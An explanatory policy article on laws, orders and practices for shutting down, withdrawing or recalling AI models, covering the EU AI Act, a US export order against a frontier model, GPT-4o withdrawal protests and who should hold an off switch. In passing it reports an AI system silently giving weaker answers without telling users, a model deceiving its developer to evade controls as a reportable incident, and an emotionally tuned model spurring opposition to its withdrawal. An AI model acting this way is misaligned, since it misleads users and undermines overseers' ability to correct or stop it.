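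Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 real cases of AI harm and try to find out what had been missing. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases, a stop would have been possible but something was missing, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technical means in the other 126.

The share of cases classified as legal gaps depends heavily on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The classifications are also uncertain, since Perez checked 24 cases on which both models had given the same answer and changed the answer in five. The pattern was reversed for agents, robots and other highly autonomous systems, where technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that a duty to build a stop function would matter most for autonomous systems, while giving someone authority to order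 a stop might help more with the rest.

Agents create another difficulty because the program that directs an agent often runs on one company's servers and the model on another's. Stopping the program leaves the model available to everyone else, while the program may keep running after the model is stopped, and instructions it has already sent may still take effect. Perez found no law that provides for stopping both.

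### Correcting a fault

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its customers. A deployer must suspend a system if using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk.

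Perez argues that these duties presuppose some way to correct or disable the system. But they also give a provider a reason to keep one, because without it the provider would struggle to act immediately. If customers hold their own copies, the Act sets no deadline for them to install the fix, and installation could take years, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

A company can also acquire these duties without having much control over the system. A recruitment firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk screening tool becomes the legal provider, even if the original company still runs the servers. Under the European Union's July amendments, the original company must tell the firm about known failures and give it technical access for testing. But Perez points out that this cooperation is mainly for showing that the system complies with the Act, not for stopping it in an emergency.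 The original company can avoid this duty to cooperate by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A narrower duty to fix faults began on 2 December 2026. The Act now bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers image generators designed for other purposes if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must include correcting misuse that people observe or report, so testing a filter once is not enough.

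The open-source exemption doesn't apply here, but the regulation's preamble takes into account how the developer released the system. A company that hosts an image generator could look for misuse and tighten its filters the same day. For downloadable weights, publishing a safer version might be a reasonable correction, even though the old one would stay in use. Regulators haven't had time to show how much they will expect.

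Since 2023, China has imposed a wider duty on providers to correct generative AI services, though the purpose of the duty is to control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses.

### Withdrawing or recalling a system

National authorities in the EU can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act, and can give the company at most 15 working days to comply. This power is limited for now because the system must break a rule that already applies, and most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

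In July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained similar powers over most systems in which one company supplies both the model and the application, as with ChatGPT. The Office must give the company its preliminary findings before ordering it to comply within a reasonable period. It can then impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

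This is not an emergency procedure, since the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers after a national authority reports a suspected breach. By contrast, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of the American order. EU product law allows regulators to skip some steps in urgent cases, but nobody has tested how fast they could make a large AI company act. National authorities are also still responsible for many products that other companies build on the same model, so a single fault could involve regulators in several countries.

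The Commission can also act against a general-purpose model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Perez notes that a provider who doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask for safety improvements only if its evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawal.

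The developer of an open-weight model couldn't fully carry out such a request. A serious attempt may be enough, because the Act defines recalling an AI system as a measure that *aims* to get it back or disable it. But that definition covers systems, not models, and it is unclear what the Commission would accept from a developer whose weights have been downloaded a million times.

Perez thinks Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can require suspension or recall without waiting for them to fail to act.

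### Export controls, licences and deletion orders

The United States has no general power to recall an AI system, so officials have used laws written for other purposes. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The government didn't publish the order, and Perez notes that it didn't state the legal basis.

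Export regulations let the department require a single company to get a licence by writing to it, without making a general rule. The June order seems to have worked this way. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies that have embedded a controlled model to find every tool that might still send it requests, and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it. A university laboratory with controlled weights could violate export rules just by letting a foreign student use them. But export regulations generally don't cover software that anyone can download. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the law used to take the model offline in an evening would probably have been of little use.

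California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, creates a limited recall duty concerning labels on AI-generated content. Some large providers must make sure that companies licensing their systems preserve the systems' ability to add a hidden label. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty could apply to a copy on the licensee's own machines, in which case the provider would have a legal claim against the licensee but no technical way to enforce it.

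American courts and regulators can also make a company delete a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used this remedy against companies that obtained training data improperly. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2022 a federal court ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected illegally from children. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to tell other companies to delete facial recognition products developed from its images.

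Deletion orders suit specialised models whose owners know where every copy is. An order generally binds the company and those working with it, but not unrelated people who have downloaded the weights. Deletion orders are also a poor tool for an emergency, because they are usually meant to stop a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have had, and because they take a long time. The FTC has to investigate and then negotiate or go to court.

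Copyright law might lead to deletion on a larger scale. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models containing its work. Such an order would affect businesses outside the dispute that had built products on those models.

### Reporting an incident

Incident reports can alert someone who is able to stop a system. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days for a widespread breach or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The EU postponed the chapter containing the rules that define high-risk systems, though not the reporting article, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to report yet.

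California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

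The reports go to California's emergency services office or a new office in New York's financial regulator. Perez objects that neither law specifies what the recipient should do next, or ensures that it has the expertise or authority to intervene. An official who received such a report might have to ask the developer to switch the model off.

Reporting also depends on the developer finding out about an incident, which is less likely with an open-weight model. SB 53 partly covers research inside large companies, which must send California summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. University models are far too small to be covered by the law, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They also fall far below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

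These thresholds count the compute used in training but not in inference. Ansari argues that a developer can stay below them by training a smaller model and make up for its size by using more compute on each question. The developer could then have a model as capable as one above the threshold without the same legal duties.

### Bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to requiring developers to have the shutdown ability that current American law assumes. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, and it went to a House subcommittee. Developers above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop inference, cut off access, block a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident of a kind defined in the bill. They would also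 have to preserve the weights and operating records for investigators.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three broader proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December, none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

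Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, because no later order can reach every copy.

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 executive order on AI invites developers to give the government early access to their models, but disclaims any authority to require approval. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. According to Perez, the accord contains nothing about halting a system.

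### What developers promise

The leading developers' own safety frameworks mostly concern models they haven't released yet. Perez compared the current versions of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks and found no commitment in any of them to withdraw a model that people are already using. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's framework calls for withholding deployment if a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

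One such halt came in August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, moved the model into isolated test environments, and continued development under the stricter controls.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, from 2022, requires teams to describe how they would roll back a deployed system or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. A customer could use those figures to plan for an emergency. But the standard doesn't clearly require teams to build these abilities.

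The most direct promise to withdraw a model is in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are not acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, declined in 2025. Each company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, but the Commission can use Article 93 if it disagrees.

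## What does a central off switch cost, and who should hold it?

A central off switch can take a useful model away from many people who did nothing wrong, and whoever controls it may act too late or for reasons unrelated to safety. Customers can limit the disruption by preparing a substitute. Preventing late or improper shutdowns requires rules about who may order one and why, and the United States had no settled process for this in June 2026. Nobody can switch off downloaded weights, so their users don't face these shutdown risks, but everyone remains exposed if the model turns out to be dangerous.

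### What customers lost in June 2026

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, its other models kept working. am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* says that new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. API requests to Fable 5 had no automatic substitute. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that they returned an error message suggesting Opus 4.8, so developers without their own fallback had to change their software.

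Public accounts of the suspension describe errors and hurried substitutions but don't estimate how much money or work customers lost. Andreas Prins, who runs SUSE's digital sovereignty business, thinks the damage was small because Fable 5 was so new. In Xataka's *Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital*, he argues that a suspension three to five months later would have hurt far more, because companies would by then have been running customer service and decision systems on the model. SUSE sells software that customers run themselves, so Prins has a reason to stress the danger. But the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, which suggests he is right about embedded models.

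The shutdown also meant that organisations using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software had to do without it for at least two weeks.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 because it had a newer model, GPT-5, not because of an emergency. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, some from people whose work routines had broken. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

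*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as a workflow built around it, and 27% described an emotional attachment. About 6% described both. The posts show that a substitute with better test scores may not replace what people have lost. However, people who post in a protest aren't typical users, so these percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT's customers as a whole.

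Many users also objected to having no warning or choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the longer campaign and found that nearly 10% were mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI.

OpenAI gave notice the second time, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but stay available through the API (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, though this meant hundreds of thousands of people. Campaigners complained in the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that 15 days broke a promise of "plenty of notice", but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

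By then OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. So although a protest is good evidence that withdrawing a model hurts people, it is poor evidence that the model is safe.

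OpenAI could easily bring GPT-4o back in 2025 because it had withdrawn the model for commercial reasons. If the model had had a serious fault, OpenAI might have refused to restore it, but it would have faced the same angry customers.

### Why a developer may act too late

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer that shuts down a model may lose income, reputation and customers, and may face legal claims if its contracts don't allow for a shutdown. Less cautious competitors can pick up the customers it loses.

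A simple calculation shows how this delays a decision. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose a day's shutdown costs the developer $10 million and its customers $20 million, and a real fault would do $1 billion of damage that day. For society as a whole, a shutdown is worthwhile once the probability that the fault is real exceeds 3%. But if the developer expects to pay for only $100 million of the damage and ignores its customers' losses, it will wait until that probability exceeds 10%.

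These numbers are invented, and different ones can produce the opposite result. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage but ignored its customers' losses would shut down at 1%, which is too soon. Fallbacks also let the developer reasonably act on weaker evidence. If they cut customers' losses to $5 million, a shutdown becomes worthwhile for society at 1.5%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the pressure. Developers can agree on refund terms in advance and write exceptions into contracts that promise a minimum uptime, so that they don't feel forced to restart a dangerous model. They could also pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, and pay a member that has to withdraw a model. The pool would need strict rules to stop a careless company from leaving the others to pay for its mistakes.

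Refunds don't stop competitors from releasing similar models. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind Fable 5 and open-source models less than a year behind. If so, withdrawing one model only delays access to similar capabilities. The delay can still be useful if software companies use it to fix flaws the model could have found.

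### Using the switch for other purposes

A company can use its control over a model against competitors. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction on requests about developing advanced language models. When the system detected such a request, it gave a weaker answer without telling the user. AI Central reports that the company disclosed the restriction on page 13 of a 319-page document. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to tell users whenever it applied.

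Anthropic called this a safeguard, but open-source researchers and AI safety experts criticised it. The restriction could slow dangerous research and protect Anthropic from rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more to the company. A hidden restriction is in one way worse than a shutdown, because customers who don't know a model's answers have become weaker have no reason to switch to another.

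Governments can also use a company's switch. The June order was the first to make a developer restrict a particular model by nationality, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). A person familiar with the order told Axios it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. An administration official said other models weren't a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos, but that any model at that level would have to go through the administration.

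Officials issued the June order in response to a real jailbreak, even if they overestimated it, so the order isn't clear evidence of misuse. The Pentagon's ban on Claude is a stronger example. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under a different law.

### One switch as a single point of failure

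A central switch can also cut off access by accident. In July, a faulty rule stopped users from selecting Fable 5 for about an hour. Automatic triggers add to this risk because, as O'Brien and colleagues warn, an alarm with too low a threshold will take a model offline unnecessarily. An attacker who gained control of the switch could do the same on purpose.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the department had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. According to Vincent, Michael worried mainly that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with an inferior model. His remedy was to use several models, which also helps if one supplier cuts off access.

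Using several vendors helps less if the same event can stop them all. Suppose that each of two vendors is unavailable with probability p, independently of the other, and that a shared cause stops both with probability c. The chance that a customer has neither is

P = c + (1 − c) × p²

If each vendor is down 1% of the time and their outages have no shared cause, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a shared cause also stops both of them 0.1% of the time, the total rises to 0.11%, or more than nine hours a year. The shared cause might be a cloud company that hosts both models, or a US government order that covers every leading American model.

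### Europe's search for alternatives

Siemens, Renault, the telecoms company Orange and the French software company ChapsVision were mixing American, Chinese and European models before the suspension, according to Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Orange said the suspension showed why Europe needs an AI service that will "never be switched off on a whim". Cedrik Neike of Siemens warned against confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency, and ChapsVision defined sovereignty as having a credible alternative ready.

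Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) reports that, according to Capgemini's chief operating officer, European cloud services can cost up to 40% more than American ones. Some companies consider the risk of being cut off by American suppliers serious enough to plan for. Prins described a Dutch firm that was choosing where to keep its backup systems and decided that an American cloud company was more likely to cut off European customers than a burst dyke was to flood the firm's data centre in the Netherlands.

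Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about what governments should do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build a competitor to Fable 5, and recommended securing access through contracts, backed by data centre investments and trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone wouldn't have helped in June, because the company had to obey the export order whatever it had promised customers.

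Francesca Musiani of CNRS, France's national research centre, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European companies still put performance ahead of sovereignty. A rare suspension may hurt many of them less than using a weaker model every day.

### The case for models that nobody can recall

Defenders of open weights object to anyone having an off switch. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt, retires the model or receives a government order. It can also keep the exact version it has tested. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who relied on it could have run it themselves or paid someone else to host it.

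Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. People can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect, and new firms can build products without asking permission. This matters most to people whom the leading developers don't serve. Gordon notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong. Open models can also be much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, compared with $50 for Fable 5, though Fable 5 is more capable.

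Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' economic output in the long run. They use it as an analogy, because there is little direct evidence on the economic effects of open-weight models.

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send private data to anyone. Orange compares running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and hanging it at home, because the model doesn't send data back. By contrast, Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has reduced its goodwill with customers.

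Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments on an unchanged copy and publish criticism without worrying that the developer will cut off their access.

For people who want these benefits, irrevocability is part of the appeal, since they can't fully rely on a model that someone else can withdraw. The Chinese developer Z.ai made this argument after the June suspension, saying that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai had just released a new open-weight model, so the suspension was also good publicity for the company.

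A downloaded model still needs hardware, staff and security updates, and it gradually falls behind newer ones. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told The Decoder that nobody should count on companies continuing to publish weights. So Europe could keep its existing copies and still become dependent again when it needs a better model.

### The case for keeping the most capable models revocable

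When nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, keeping it behind an API lets the developer decide later whether to publish the weights. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3.

Toh and Jain accept the benefits of open weights but argue that access should narrow as models become more capable. They propose publishing modest models for education, releasing stronger ones for research and business under more conditions, and offering the most capable only through revocable access. They would also consider autonomy, so an agent that can obtain resources or create other agents might belong in the most restricted group even if its test scores wouldn't put it there.

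As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but they warned that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Toh and Jain report that in 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions but recommended preparing to act as models improved. Models have become much more capable since then, so that finding is weak support for publishing the weights of today's strongest models.

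The case for revocable models depends partly on how soon somebody else publishes a similar one. If Schneier's estimate is right, keeping one model behind an API delays open access to its abilities by less than a year. That may be long enough to fix vulnerable software, but probably not to prepare for a new kind of biological weapon.

A reasonable compromise for many customers is to use a leading model through an API and keep an older open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback. They would still have a model if they lost API access, and nobody would have to publish the most dangerous weights. This wouldn't satisfy a government that needs the best available model to defend its networks and doesn't trust the US government to keep providing it.

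### Preparing for a shutdown

| Remedy | How it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | Essential work continues | Money and time for testing, and often some quality |
| Several vendors | One company's decision doesn't stop everything | Simplicity, since each model needs its own prompts and security checks |
| Staged restrictions | Most customers keep some service | Certainty, because the fault may still be within reach |
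| Priority list for critical users | Emergency services and similar users keep access | A complete shutdown |
| Legal process for orders | Officials have to justify a shutdown | Some speed and secrecy |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Staff discover what depends on the model | Some working time, and a risk of causing real failures |

The National CIO Review (2026) advises customers to choose a substitute for each task according to its risks, instead of relying on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model. For example, a company might let Opus 4.8 summarise meetings but send medical questions to staff until someone has tested the model on such questions. A fallback from the same vendor may share the original model's fault, or become unavailable too if the shutdown order covers the whole vendor.

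Keeping a service running for a priority list of customers can undermine a shutdown. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to get past another company's filters. That company considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. A priority list is safer when the danger comes from ordinary users than when it comes from skilled hackers or the model itself.

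A rehearsal can be as simple as blocking the model for an hour on a quiet afternoon and seeing what stops working. A hospital would have to start with a test copy of its systems, because it can't risk disrupting patient care.

### Who should hold the switch?

The developer of an API-only model already has the switch and can act fastest, but if it decides alone, it may put its income ahead of other people's safety. If only the government decides, officials may misjudge technical evidence or use the switch to pressure a company. Requiring both to agree would prevent some mistaken shutdowns, but in June it would have left Fable 5 running while the two sides argued, which could have been disastrous if the danger had been as serious as officials feared.

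A better arrangement would let either the developer or a public authority stop a model, and require the authority to justify its order soon afterwards. The order could expire after a few days unless a court or an independent technical body confirmed it. A bad order would still disrupt customers for those few days, and the reviewers might have to examine some evidence in private to avoid publicising a jailbreak.

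Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After Fable 5 returned, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the US government still had no set process for approving frontier models. Some bills before Congress would create one.

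Somebody also has to decide when a model can return and which models need to be revocable. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to help check a repaired model, and want developers to retire a model they can't reliably repair. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body set the criteria for restricting access. Developers could classify their own models faster, but nobody would check their work. Thresholds written into law tend to be crude and slow to change.

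Even a fair American process would leave people elsewhere dependent on decisions made in Washington. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore allies' access to Anthropic's models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Such a scheme could spare allies from a future ban, but they would still need a fallback unless it limited the US government's power to remove them.
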